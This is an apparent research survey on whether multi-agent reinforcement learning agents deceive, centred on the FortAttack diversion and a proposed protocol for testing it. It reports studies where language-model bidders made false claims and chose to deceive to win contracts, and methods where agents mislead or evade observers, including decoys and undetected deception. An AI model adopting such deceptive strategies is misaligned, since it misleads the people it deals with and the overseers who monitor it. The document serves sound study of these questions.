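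*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as deceptive if it regularly leads others to believe falsehoods in pursuit of some end other than the truth. Producing those beliefs need not be the system's goal.

In 2023, Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, which Starace and colleagues restate. Agent S deceives agent T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision or action, T believes the claim, the claim is false, and S does not believe it. An agent believes a claim, in this sense, if it acts as though the claim were true, so one can apply the definition to programs without looking for thoughts inside them.

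None of these definitions requires a lie. Starace and Soule built a game character that steers players away from their goals, and used language models as the players. In 95.8% of cases, the character misled them with true statements and slanted framing rather than fabrications.

### What the guards could be mistaken about

Barton Whaley, who studied military deception, divided it into hiding the real and showing the false. The fort attackers don't obviously do either. The guards can see the lone attacker on the left throughout, so it is never hidden, though it may be unattended. The attackers on the right are also a real threat, so guards who treat them as dangerous are correct.

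A better candidate for the guards' mistake is the assumption that they can deal with the attacker on the left later. Guards who keep firing to the right act as though they will have time to turn round. This may be true early in the attack, because the lone attacker is still far from the fort and the others are close, but it becomes false some steps later. The guards would then be wrong about what will happen, while having correct information about where everyone is.

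The guards could not have been lulled into this mistake, because their policy, as Deka and Sycara describe it, reads only the current state of the game. If a programmer started a game with all the agents in the positions, headings and velocities they have halfway through a diversion, the guards would choose their actions with the same probabilities as if the attack had been played from the start. The advance on the right can therefore affect their later actions only through its physical results, such as where the guards now stand, which way they face and who is dead. A guard's "belief" can only mean how it responds to the present state, or how much weight its network gives each attacker.

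The guards' critic, which estimates future reward, is the closest thing they have to an expectation. If its estimate stayed high while the attackers split up, and fell only when the lone attacker had almost reached the fort, the guards' training program would have a measurable false expectation. But the critic does not choose the guards' actions, and Deka and Sycara do not report its estimates.

### Misdirection and overload

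Guards may lose to a divided attack through misdirection, where they respond to the wrong attackers, or through overload, where they have too many attackers to deal with. Misdirected guards could have stopped the attacker who got through if the others hadn't drawn them away, but overloaded guards could not have stopped the attack whatever they did. Overload doesn't require deception. For example, when a chess player's knight attacks the king and queen at once, the opponent sees both threats and still loses the queen.

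Suppose one guard can stop the lone attacker. If four guards can hold off the attackers on the right, the team of five can cover both sides, so turning all five to the right is a mistake. If the right side needs all five, the guards will lose even if they judge the situation perfectly.

Deka and Sycara's pictures fit both explanations, because a misdirected guard and an overloaded one would each give more weight to a nearby aggressive attacker and turn to the other too late. The next stage of training is some evidence against unavoidable overload, since the guards then learned to stop the attackers with the same lasers and no extra players. But they did this by covering a wider region, so they may have been in better positions before the attack developed. The earlier guards may have made their mistake when they let the attackers draw them to the right. From there, they may have had no way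 to cover both sides, so misdirection early in an attack can cause overload later on.

Besides how fast they can shoot and turn, the guards are limited by their network, whose attention weights over the attackers must add up to 1. Suppose the attacker on the left has an attention score of 0 and each attacker on the right has a score of 1. With one attacker on the right, the weight on the left attacker is $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. With four on the right, it is $1/(1+4e)$, or about 0.08. The network's summary of the opposing team then contains much less information about the left attacker, even though that attacker's behaviour and score have not changed. The guards could therefore neglect an attacker they had time to shoot just because there were more attackers on the other side.

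A diversion can make the guards believe something false only if it works by misdirection rather than overload. To tell the two apart, experiments must independently vary how many attackers the guards face and where the guards are looking.

### Whether the label fits

The best argument for Deka and Sycara's label comes from how the guards learned. In earlier stages, the attackers that got into the fort were those that pressed forward, so a rapid advance was a reliable sign of danger. The divided attack probably exploited the guards' learned response to this sign, and it became common because they responded that way. The plover's display evolved similarly, by exploiting foxes' usually sensible habit of chasing injured birds. This comparison holds even if the attackers on the right fake nothing, because a real threat can mislead, just as a true statement can.

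The diversion may not be deception, because the attackers on the right may be trying to reach the fort for their own reward. If so, they would advance whether or not this drew the guards, and the attacker on the left would be exploiting an opening it did not create. Similarly, a pickpocket who steals from people watching a fire does not deceive them about the fire. The attackers that produce the signal are also not the one that receives the large reward, so the requirement that the sender benefits is easiest to meet if the whole team is treated as the sender.

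The diversion comes closest to Chen and colleagues' definition. It could benefit the attacking team, and the guards' response was reasonable given what had worked before. But Chen and colleagues also look for recurrence and a tested effect on the receiver, and the fort experiment provides evidence of neither. Park and colleagues' definition would also require evidence that the guards were systematically misdirected, since guards can be overloaded without holding a false belief.

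Ward and colleagues' definition is the hardest to meet. If acting as though a claim is true counts as believing it, the guards may believe that the left does not need defending yet, while the attacker that goes in there acts as though it does. That would satisfy the two conditions about belief. The condition about intention is harder to satisfy, because nobody has shown that the advance on the right depends on its effect on the guards. It is fair to call what the pictures show a diversion, but deception is still a hypothesis about why the attack works.

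### Rewards for an opponent's mistake

Other researchers have rewarded deception directly. In 2017, Lowe and colleagues introduced a task called physical deception, in which a team's reward depends on an opponent's error. Ghiya and Sycara (2020), in *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, trained teams on a task of this kind, using the simulator on which Deka and Sycara built FortAttack. There is one landmark per team member, and one of the landmarks is the target. The team knows which one, but the adversary has to infer it from how the team moves. The deception reward increases with the adversary's distance from the target.

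Teams that trained on this reward alone learned nothing sensible. Ghiya and Sycara therefore first taught teams to cover all the landmarks and then gradually added the deception reward. The agent at the target learned to stay a little away from it. For teams of two, raising the weight of the deception reward from 10% to 40% reduced the average number of times the adversary selected the target from 19.8 to 11.6. It also reduced the time that the teams properly covered the landmarks from 38.5 to 14.4 time steps per episode.

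These figures measure the adversary's errors directly, but the adversary followed a fixed rule of heading for whichever landmark had a team member closest to it. The team learned to exploit this rule, much as the fort attackers may have exploited the guards' habits. However, the adversary doesn't know which landmark is the target and the team does, so its choice of landmark can be a wrong guess. The fort's guards have no such hidden fact to guess.

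Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, went further and rewarded agents for an estimated change in other players' beliefs. In the main version of their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, a red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and a green soldier collects wood. Only the red soldier can see which team the others belong to, so the blue soldiers have to work this out from how the others act.

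The method, Bayesian belief manipulation, rewards red for actions that make its true role seem less likely. It is based on the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_*(a\mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a\mid h)\,P(z)}$$

The numerator is the probability that a player with red's true role would take action $a$ in situation $h$. The denominator is the probability an observer would give that action, averaged over red's possible roles $z$ and weighted by the observer's current belief $P(z)$ in each. By Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply its belief in the true role by $\rho$. Red receives a bonus of $-\log\rho$, calculated from its own estimates of the observer's beliefs.

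Suppose an observer thinks a player who is actually red has a 25% chance of being red, 25% of being green and 50% of being blue. A red player would shoot in a certain direction 60% of the time, and a green or blue player 10% of the time. If the player shoots in that direction, $\rho$ is 0.6/0.225, or about 2.67, so the observer's suspicion that the player is red rises from 25% to 67% and the bonus is −0.98. If the player collects wood instead, which a green player would do 70% of the time and a red or blue player 10%, $\rho$ is 0.4, so the suspicion falls to 10% and the bonus is +0.92.

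In the fort, this bonus would always be zero. The attackers all run the same policy, so $\pi_z$ would be the same for every role even if we called the attackers on the right "diverters" and the one on the left the "infiltrator". The numerator and denominator are then equal, so $\rho$ is 1 whatever an attacker does, and no attacker can pass itself off as a different kind of attacker.

Aitchison and colleagues ran four training runs with the bonus, which made up about a quarter of red's reward, and four without it. The average probability that blue players gave to others' true roles was 0.617 ± 0.08 against red players trained with the bonus and 0.707 ± 0.07 against those trained without it. Blue players who knew only their own role and the size of each team would have averaged 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed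 nothing, but their margin of error is too wide to establish this. Red became better at hiding its role with the bonus but still lost most games. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where −10 is a loss and 10 a win.

Aitchison and colleagues also calculated the bonus for players who never received it. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, but green became increasingly deceptive. They suspect that red was pretending to be green, which made blue hostile to green players, so green gained by not looking green. This is a closer parallel to the fort diversion than red's rewarded deception, since no reward encouraged green to mislead anyone. It is also better documented in one respect, because the bonus gives a numerical estimate of how much green's actions would mislead an observer.

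### Feints and unpredictability

A boxer who starts a punch and pulls it back hopes that the opponent will block the wrong side. Liu and Peng (2024), in *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, taught simulated boxers to do this. They divided punches into reaching out, hitting and pulling back, and made feints by combining parts of these movements. A feint earns nothing by itself, so they evaluated it together with the attack that follows:

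$$R_{\text{short}}=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{feint}}\alpha_t R_t+\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{attack}}\alpha'_t R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the game's reward at time $t$. The weights $\alpha_t$ on the feint are small, so its lack of reward has little effect, and the weights $\alpha'_t$ on the attack are large. Other terms account for later rewards and how much the feint changes the range of situations in the game.

Liu and Peng mainly measured the reward from the game. With each of four training methods, a boxer that could feint earned more than its opponent. In fights of three against three, it also earned more than its own teammates, who could not feint. These results do not show how often opponents defended the wrong side. The feinting boxer also had a second policy and could simulate the next few steps, and it feinted only when the simulation predicted a higher return. Some of its advantage may therefore have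 come from planning ahead.

A boxer feints by threatening a punch that will not land. Chen and colleagues describe a feint as a display of false intentions. The attackers on the right of the fort are not feinting in this sense, because they carry their attack through and would win if the guards did not stop them.

Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, reward an agent for being hard to predict. After each episode, their program fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the agent's actions and tests how often it predicts other actions from the same episode correctly. The agent's final reward is

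$$R_{\text{final}}=\big[(1-\lambda)R_{\text{task}}+\lambda(1-2A)\big](H-T)$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the result of the task, $A$ is the surrogate's accuracy, $\lambda$ is the weight on being unpredictable, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode and $T$ is when this one ended. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the agent succeeds, so that $R_{\text{task}}$ is 1, after 40 of 100 steps. It receives 12 if the surrogate predicts 80% of its actions, and 42 if the surrogate predicts only 30%.

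In one of two test games, a minnow tries to cross an arena without being caught by a shark. Across 300 test episodes, minnows trained with $\lambda=0.5$ best combined success with unpredictability. Higher values of $\lambda$ made them erratic. Adding random noise to an ordinary minnow's movements did not make it as hard to predict, so the training had produced more than randomness. One minnow swam briefly towards the shark and then curved away, which Shymanski and colleagues compare to baiting a predator.

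They define deception as $1-A$, the share of actions that the surrogate fails to predict. This does not measure whether the shark was deceived, because the shark always steered straight at the minnow's current position and made no predictions that could be wrong. Even an opponent that does predict can find actions unpredictable without forming a false belief, since it may know that it cannot tell what will happen. A fort team that always sent four attackers right and one left could score low on this measure and still beat guards that never learned to look left.

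### Language models that lied to win contracts

*Evolving Deception* studies agents that can state falsehoods outright. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language models 50 scenarios in which they bid for a client's contract. Each bidder had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and deadlines. The client chose a winner based only on the bidders' public statements, and an auditor compared these statements with the private profiles. GPT-4o played both client and auditor, and the bidders were six leading models of late 2025.

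In one version, the instructions did not mention deception. After a session, a bidder could review what had happened and rewrite its own instructions, but its weights stayed the same. The averages for the six models before and after one such revision were:

| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
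| Turns containing a falsehood | 48% | 63% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes deception emerge spontaneously, but the bidders were already making false claims in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model, before they had revised anything. Revision made false claims more common. It may also have improved the bids in other ways, since the bidders' success rose much more steeply than their use of false claims.

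Bidders guided towards honesty could also win. Gemini-2.5-Pro won all its contracts under this guidance, though not necessarily honestly. With the guidance, Gemini and another model, Kimi-K2, made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders without it, although a smaller share of their turns contained false claims. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as greater rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as the number of deceptive claims.

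The bidders' written reflections provide evidence about intention that the fort experiment lacks. Without guidance, Gemini chose to deceive in 80% of its turns and Qwen3-Max-Preview in 60%. The models also recognised all of their own falsehoods that the auditor had found. Chen and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not express a real intention, but here it at least matches what the bidders did. The study has less evidence about the client's beliefs. It counts false claims and contracts won, but does not show which false claims the client believed or whether they decided the result.

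These models had already learned from vast amounts of human writing, including sales pitches, bluffs and lies, and could draw on it from their first bid. Their deception was emergent only in the sense that nobody had told them to deceive in this game. The fort attackers started with random weights and no examples of play, so they could learn to divide only from the game's rewards and the guards' responses. The bidding study gives much clearer evidence of deception than the fort study does, but weaker evidence on whether competition can create deceptive behaviour in agents that have never encountered deception.

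## Recognising a diversion in play

The bidding models wrote down reasons for what they did, but the fort attackers left only their movements and the numbers inside their networks. Watching the play and inspecting the networks can suggest that the attackers diverted the guards, but changing something in the game and seeing what happens gives stronger evidence.

### Stories read into replays

A replay can show that one attacker held back while four advanced, and that the guards were firing to the right when the fifth got in. Viewers tend to assume that the guards would have stopped the fifth attacker if the other four had stayed away, but the replay can't show this. Deka and Sycara describe the attacker on the left as waiting quietly for its moment, but an attacker that was just slow to set off would look the same on screen.

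In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test stories of this kind. They looked at papers that explain game-playing agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choices. They found 46 claims about what agents were doing, only three of which had more direct experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The claim is that trained agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but when the researchers reflected the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side, the map did not highlight it there. This counts against the idea that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels wherever they are.

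Other explanations can't be tested. Atrey and colleagues quote a claim that an agent saw a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and point out that it is unclear what could prove this wrong. The claim that a fort guard did not know it "was being deceived" is also untestable unless we specify what the guard would have done if it had known.

Scoring each agent's contribution does not necessarily help identify a diversion in a replay. *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) describes a StarCraft battle in which one of three agents leads four enemies away while its teammates kill the fifth. The agent leading the enemies away receives the highest contribution score, 1.337. The paper treats the match between scores and play as confirmation that its method works. However, both come from the same episode, run without intervention, so their agreement does not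 show what the enemies would have done if that agent had stayed with its team.

### Attention weights and influence

A guard's attention weights are closer to its decision than anything on screen. In Deka and Sycara's pictures, the weights shift to the waiting attacker only when it is too late. Researchers have studied whether a large weight means a large influence, but mostly in networks that read text.

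Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights with how much a network's output changed when they removed each word in turn. For networks that read text in both directions and carry context from word to word, the average rank correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across their data sets, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also searched for different weights that would give the same answer. For one negative film review, the network put much of its attention on "waste", but they found weights that favoured "was" instead and hardly changed the prediction.

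In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed the conclusion. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a summary of the debate, they argue that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation and propose four tests of when it can be one. The same summary reports that Serrano and Smith changed attention weights directly and found that the largest weights often did not correspond to what mattered most to the prediction.

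Attention weights may be a better guide to influence in the fort network than in most text networks. Jain and Wallace found that the weights agreed much more closely with other measures of importance in simple networks that process each word separately and then average the results, and the guards' network handles attackers in a similar way. But an attacker's contribution to the guard's summary is its weight multiplied by its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. Suppose agent 8 has a weight of 0.6 and agent 9 a weight of 0.1. If the numbers in agent 9's embedding are eight times as large as those in agent 8's, agent 9 contributes more to the summary, in a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. If all the attackers had the same embedding, changing the weights would not change the summary.

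A more direct measure would be to delete agent 9 from a guard's input and see how the guard's action probabilities change. If the probability of turning left fell only from 10% to 9%, agent 9 would have almost no influence on that choice, even if its ring were large.

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers graph-network policies, also treats attention weights as a natural first step but unreliable on their own. Even a perfect measure of influence would cover only one decision at a time. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) notes that such methods handle long-term patterns of behaviour poorly. A diversion is such a pattern, because a guard can respond sensibly at every step and still end up facing the wrong way.

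### Probe tasks

In a probe task, researchers place trained agents in a situation where a particular behaviour would clearly help, and count how often it occurs. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used one to test passing in two-against-two soccer, before several of them worked on the humanoid footballers. One player has the ball, both opponents stand in front of it in the centre, and its teammate is off to the left or right. Liu and colleagues ran the probe on two snapshots of the same agent and counted passes and interceptions in the first 100 time steps, or five seconds, over 100 episodes for each position of the teammate:

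| Training so far | Position of teammate | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | One side | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion steps | Other side | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion steps | One side | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion steps | Other side | 56 | 27 |

Total passes rose from 31 to 132, and interceptions fell from 190 to 51. Testing with the teammate on each side matters because a player that always kicked left would seem to pass well if its teammate only ever stood there.

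The probe gave a clearer picture than ordinary matches, in which the overall frequency of passes stayed flat throughout training and only passes of more than 10 metres became much more common. Its counts may still include accidental passes, because Liu and colleagues define a pass as two kicks in a row by players of the same team. They describe the early agent as always trying to dribble the ball by itself, yet they counted 31 passes when the teammate was on one side.

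A similar probe for the fort could place four attackers on the right and one on the left, all equally far from the fort, with the guards in the middle. Researchers would run it with the attackers from each checkpoint, then repeat it with left and right reversed. If the lone attacker held back at checkpoint 1600 but not at 650 or 1240, the attackers would have learned to wait in that situation. The probe would not show whether the other four attackers' advance affected the guards.

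### Finding out which facts a policy uses

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, built networks that are easier to inspect. A concept bottleneck policy first estimates a set of facts that a person would recognise, such as where a teammate is or whether it is carrying soup, and then chooses its action from these estimates alone. Training adds a penalty for wrong estimates to the usual objective:

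$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_C$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss, $L_C$ measures the errors in the estimates, and $\lambda$ sets their weight. After training, researchers can overwrite one estimate with a fixed value and measure how far the agent's reward falls.

Grupen used this to identify roles in capture the flag. The red team was losing at episode 45 of training but winning clearly by episode 55. At that point, one red player lost reward when Grupen overwrote its estimates about itself, its own flag or the blue attacker. The other depended on its estimates about both flags and all the other players. Grupen took the first player to be a defender and the second to be a flag attacker, and watching the games confirmed this. The two red players trained independently, so unlike the fort attackers, they were not copies of one network.

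The method can also correct a mistaken interpretation of the agents' behaviour. In a version of Cleanup, the river and orchard game, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together under these changes, which suggested that they were coordinating. A closer analysis showed that neither relied on estimates about the other. Agent 1 used its estimates of the pollution and of agent 4, which cleaned the river, to decide when to collect apples. When Grupen disturbed those estimates, agent 1 got lost and ran into agent 2.

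A fall in reward also needs careful interpretation, because the overwritten estimate may be one that never occurred in training. The fall may then show only that the network handles unfamiliar values poorly. In a cooking game where two agents depended heavily on each other's orientation, Grupen checked this by comparing realistic replacement values with unrealistic ones, and the results were consistent. When the agents were retrained without orientation as a concept, they came to depend on whether the teammate had soup. The method therefore shows what one trained network relies on, which may be a fairly arbitrary cue.

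*Escaping Local Views* (2026) does something similar with concepts that the network learns without labels. In a StarCraft battle that the team otherwise always won, switching off any one of four concepts cut the win rate to 0% or 10%. Each test used only ten episodes, but drops this large are unlikely to be chance. The results show that the team needs these concepts, but not which tactics they support.

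The fort network does not need a concept bottleneck, because its inputs are already positions, orientations and velocities. Researchers could test whether the waiting attacker's timing depends on where the guards are facing by changing only that attacker's input so that the guards appear to face left.

### An intervention protocol for the fort

The networks released for checkpoint 1600 would allow a direct test of the diversion. A program would play normal games until the attackers split up, save the game state, and then continue from it once normally and once under each intervention.

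The program needs a rule to identify the infiltrator when the attackers split. For example, the infiltrator could be an attacker that is in the opposite half of the field from all its teammates and at least 0.4 units further from the fort than their average distance. The other attackers are then the diverters. The rule must not depend on which attacker later enters the fort, because choosing infiltrators only from those that got in would make their success rate 100% by definition.

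The interventions are:

- **Hide the diverters.** The program deletes them from the guards' input but leaves them in the game, where the infiltrator still sees them. The guards' network can handle this because it accepts any number of attackers.
- **Delay the diverters.** The program holds them still for 30 steps while the infiltrator repeats its moves from the normal game.
- **Mirror the diverters' side.** The program reflects their positions, headings and velocities, so that they attack on the same side as the infiltrator.
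- **Swap places.** The program exchanges the infiltrator with one of the diverters, and whichever attacker now stands in the infiltrator's place counts as the infiltrator.

Only the infiltrator's entries into the fort count. Diverters that the guards can't see will often get in themselves, which doesn't show whether they help a teammate. Because the game normally ends at the first entry, the program should remove any diverter that reaches the fort and let the game continue. It should also switch off the diverters' lasers, since diverters could otherwise help the infiltrator by killing guards that can't see them. Both changes have to apply to the normal games as well.

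Removing the diverters altogether would also change what the infiltrator sees. If it then failed more often, that might be because its own behaviour had changed, not the guards'. Atrey and colleagues use the term "fat-hand" for interventions that change more than the experimenter intended.

The diverters may help by misdirecting the guards or by overloading them. It is also possible that the infiltrator gets in at the same time as the others attack only by coincidence, for example because the guards neglect the left anyway. The explanations lead to different expectations for the infiltrator's entries:

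| Intervention | Misdirection | Overload | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the diverters | Fall | Fall | Little change |
| Delay the diverters | Fall | Fall | Little change |
| Mirror the diverters' side | Fall | Stay high | Little change |
| Swap places | No change | No change | No change |

Hiding the diverters can't show whether the guards were misdirected or overloaded, because guards that see only one attacker have nothing to distract them and little to do. Mirroring keeps the number of attackers the same but draws the guards towards the infiltrator, so it should help the guards if misdirection was the problem. It could also help them in another way, though, because shots at the diverters may now hit the infiltrator by accident.

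A further test could therefore force one guard to cover the left. If that guard stopped the infiltrator and the other four still held the right, this would suggest misdirection. If the four could not hold the right, it would suggest overload. The test would also have to count the diverters' entries.

The delay test is worth repeating with the infiltrator free to choose its own moves, to see whether it also sets off later or still goes in at the usual time. Swapping the agents' places only checks the program for errors, because the network does not use player numbers.

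Suppose the infiltrator gets in 124 times in 200 normal episodes, or 62%, and 48 times in 200 episodes with the diverters hidden, or 24%. The difference is 38 percentage points. If we treat the episodes as independent, the 95% interval is

$$0.38 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{200}+\frac{0.24\times0.76}{200}} \approx 0.38 \pm 0.09$$

The effect is therefore probably between 29 and 47 points, so coincidence alone would not explain it. The infiltrator would still get in 24% of the time without a diversion, so a single replay of a successful entry could easily show one that didn't need the diversion. With 50 episodes of each kind, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 18 points.

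Mirroring the diverters' side would then help to distinguish misdirection from overload. Misdirection would be the better explanation if the infiltrator's success rate fell to about 25%, and overload would be if it stayed near 60%. The margin of error covers only chance differences between episodes, not differences between training runs.

This protocol tests an existing suspicion. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) describe a way to search more widely. They add random disturbances to an agent's actions, record how its total reward changes, and fit a simpler causal model to the results. They tested this on tasks such as robot table tennis. In the fort, researchers could disturb the diverters' actions in the same way and look for when this most affected the infiltrator's chances.

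### Inferring goals, and the use of decoys

Sometimes an observer can only watch. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour, reversing the usual direction of training. One common version, maximum entropy, assumes that an agent is more likely to take a path $\tau$ if the path has a higher total reward $R(\tau)$:

$$P(\tau)=\frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{\sum_{\tau'}\exp(R(\tau'))}$$

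If an agent has two possible paths, with rewards of 2 and 1, it should take the better one about 73% of the time. The method searches for the reward function that makes the observed paths most likely.

An attacker trying to reach the fort and one trying to draw fire could both advance on the right, so their paths would not reveal much about which one is trying to reach the fort.

An agent can also act to mislead observers who make this kind of inference. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, simulated a computer network with five agents that can wait, defend themselves or reset. In one scenario, one agent is real and four are decoys, whose rewards are 1% as large. An adversary watches all five, infers their rewards and attacks the one that seems most important.

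For what Kim and colleagues call diversionary deception, the defenders choose their behaviour to maximise

$$\sum_i r_i x_i+\beta\sum_i (x_i-x_i^*)^2$$

Here $i$ runs over every pair of state and action. $r_i$ is the reward for taking that action in that state, and $x_i$ is how often the system does so, with later times counting for less. $x_i^*$ is the same frequency under the best policy without deception. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, rewards the system for behaving differently from that policy.

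An adversary using a neural network to infer the rewards picked the real agent in all 100 runs when $\beta$ was between 0 and 0.3. At 0.4 it always picked a decoy, while the system kept 98% of its best possible reward. The system probably lost so little because the decoys' own rewards are so small that they give up little by behaving oddly.

More deception was not always better. At a weight of 0.9, the adversary picked the real agent in 42 of 100 runs, more often than any single decoy and about twice as often as random guessing would. A second method, targeted deception, steers behaviour so that one chosen decoy looks important. At a weight of 0.02, the adversary picked that decoy every time.

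The adversary in these tests did not expect deception, and Kim and colleagues leave for future work the case of an observer that does. Zhou, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*, study a game in which the observing team responds by planting patterns that influence how the other team behaves. Even an observer that suspects deception may fail to detect it. Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, designed disturbances to an agent's path that mislead an observer who tests for deception as evidence arrives. In their simulations, the deception escaped detection with a probability close to 1.

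Each of the fort attackers on the right can win the game, so they are not decoys in this sense. But the results show why passively watching agents gives only weak evidence about their goals, especially when they gain from misleading the observer.

### Games with assigned secret roles

In some games, the rules assign secret roles, so researchers know the roles that players are trying to work out. Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play *Hidden Agenda*, in which four crewmates collect fuel while one impostor tries to freeze them. Only the impostor knows everyone's role. From time to time, the players vote on whom to remove. They can see each other's votes and change their own during the round, and this voting is their only explicit communication.

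During training, an extra part of each crewmate's network predicted the other players' roles from the crewmate's memory. The prediction error measures how much the memory reveals about who the impostor is. In three of ten training runs, the crewmates came to win mainly by voting, and in two by collecting fuel. The impostor dominated the other five. In the runs that favoured the crewmates, the prediction error fell early. By the end it was similar in all the runs, presumably because the impostors had become better at hiding.

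Researchers can't calculate such an error for the fort without first deciding which attacker counts as the infiltrator, since the game assigns no roles within a team. The measure also shows only what information a crewmate's memory contains, not whether the crewmate uses it. Votes give some evidence of that. In one episode, the impostor tried to freeze a crewmate and missed, and that crewmate immediately voted for the impostor and kept doing so at almost every step. Kopparapu and colleagues interpreted the episode afterwards, so their account has some of the weaknesses of any story told from a replay.

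Players' statements provide further evidence. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of the language model Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, another game of crewmates and impostors. The program recorded each player's actions, written reasoning and statements, so researchers can check whether an impostor that says it was in one room was actually in another.

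Another language model, Gemini, sorted the statements by type. Both sides mostly made suggestions or gave instructions. Statements of fact, including denials and explanations, made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said. With nearly 35,000 statements, this difference is too large to be due to chance, but Gemini gave the same label in all three attempts for only 41% of the statements.

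The labels for deception were more consistent, with 87% agreement across all three attempts. Of the deceptive statements, 91.2% were vague or evasive and only 2.2% were outright false. This limits the use of the game's records as proof of deception, because vague statements, unlike false ones, usually don't contradict them. An honest player who saw little may also be just as vague. Players made more deceptive statements in games with more ejections, perhaps partly because those games had more meetings. No type of deception reliably predicted who won.
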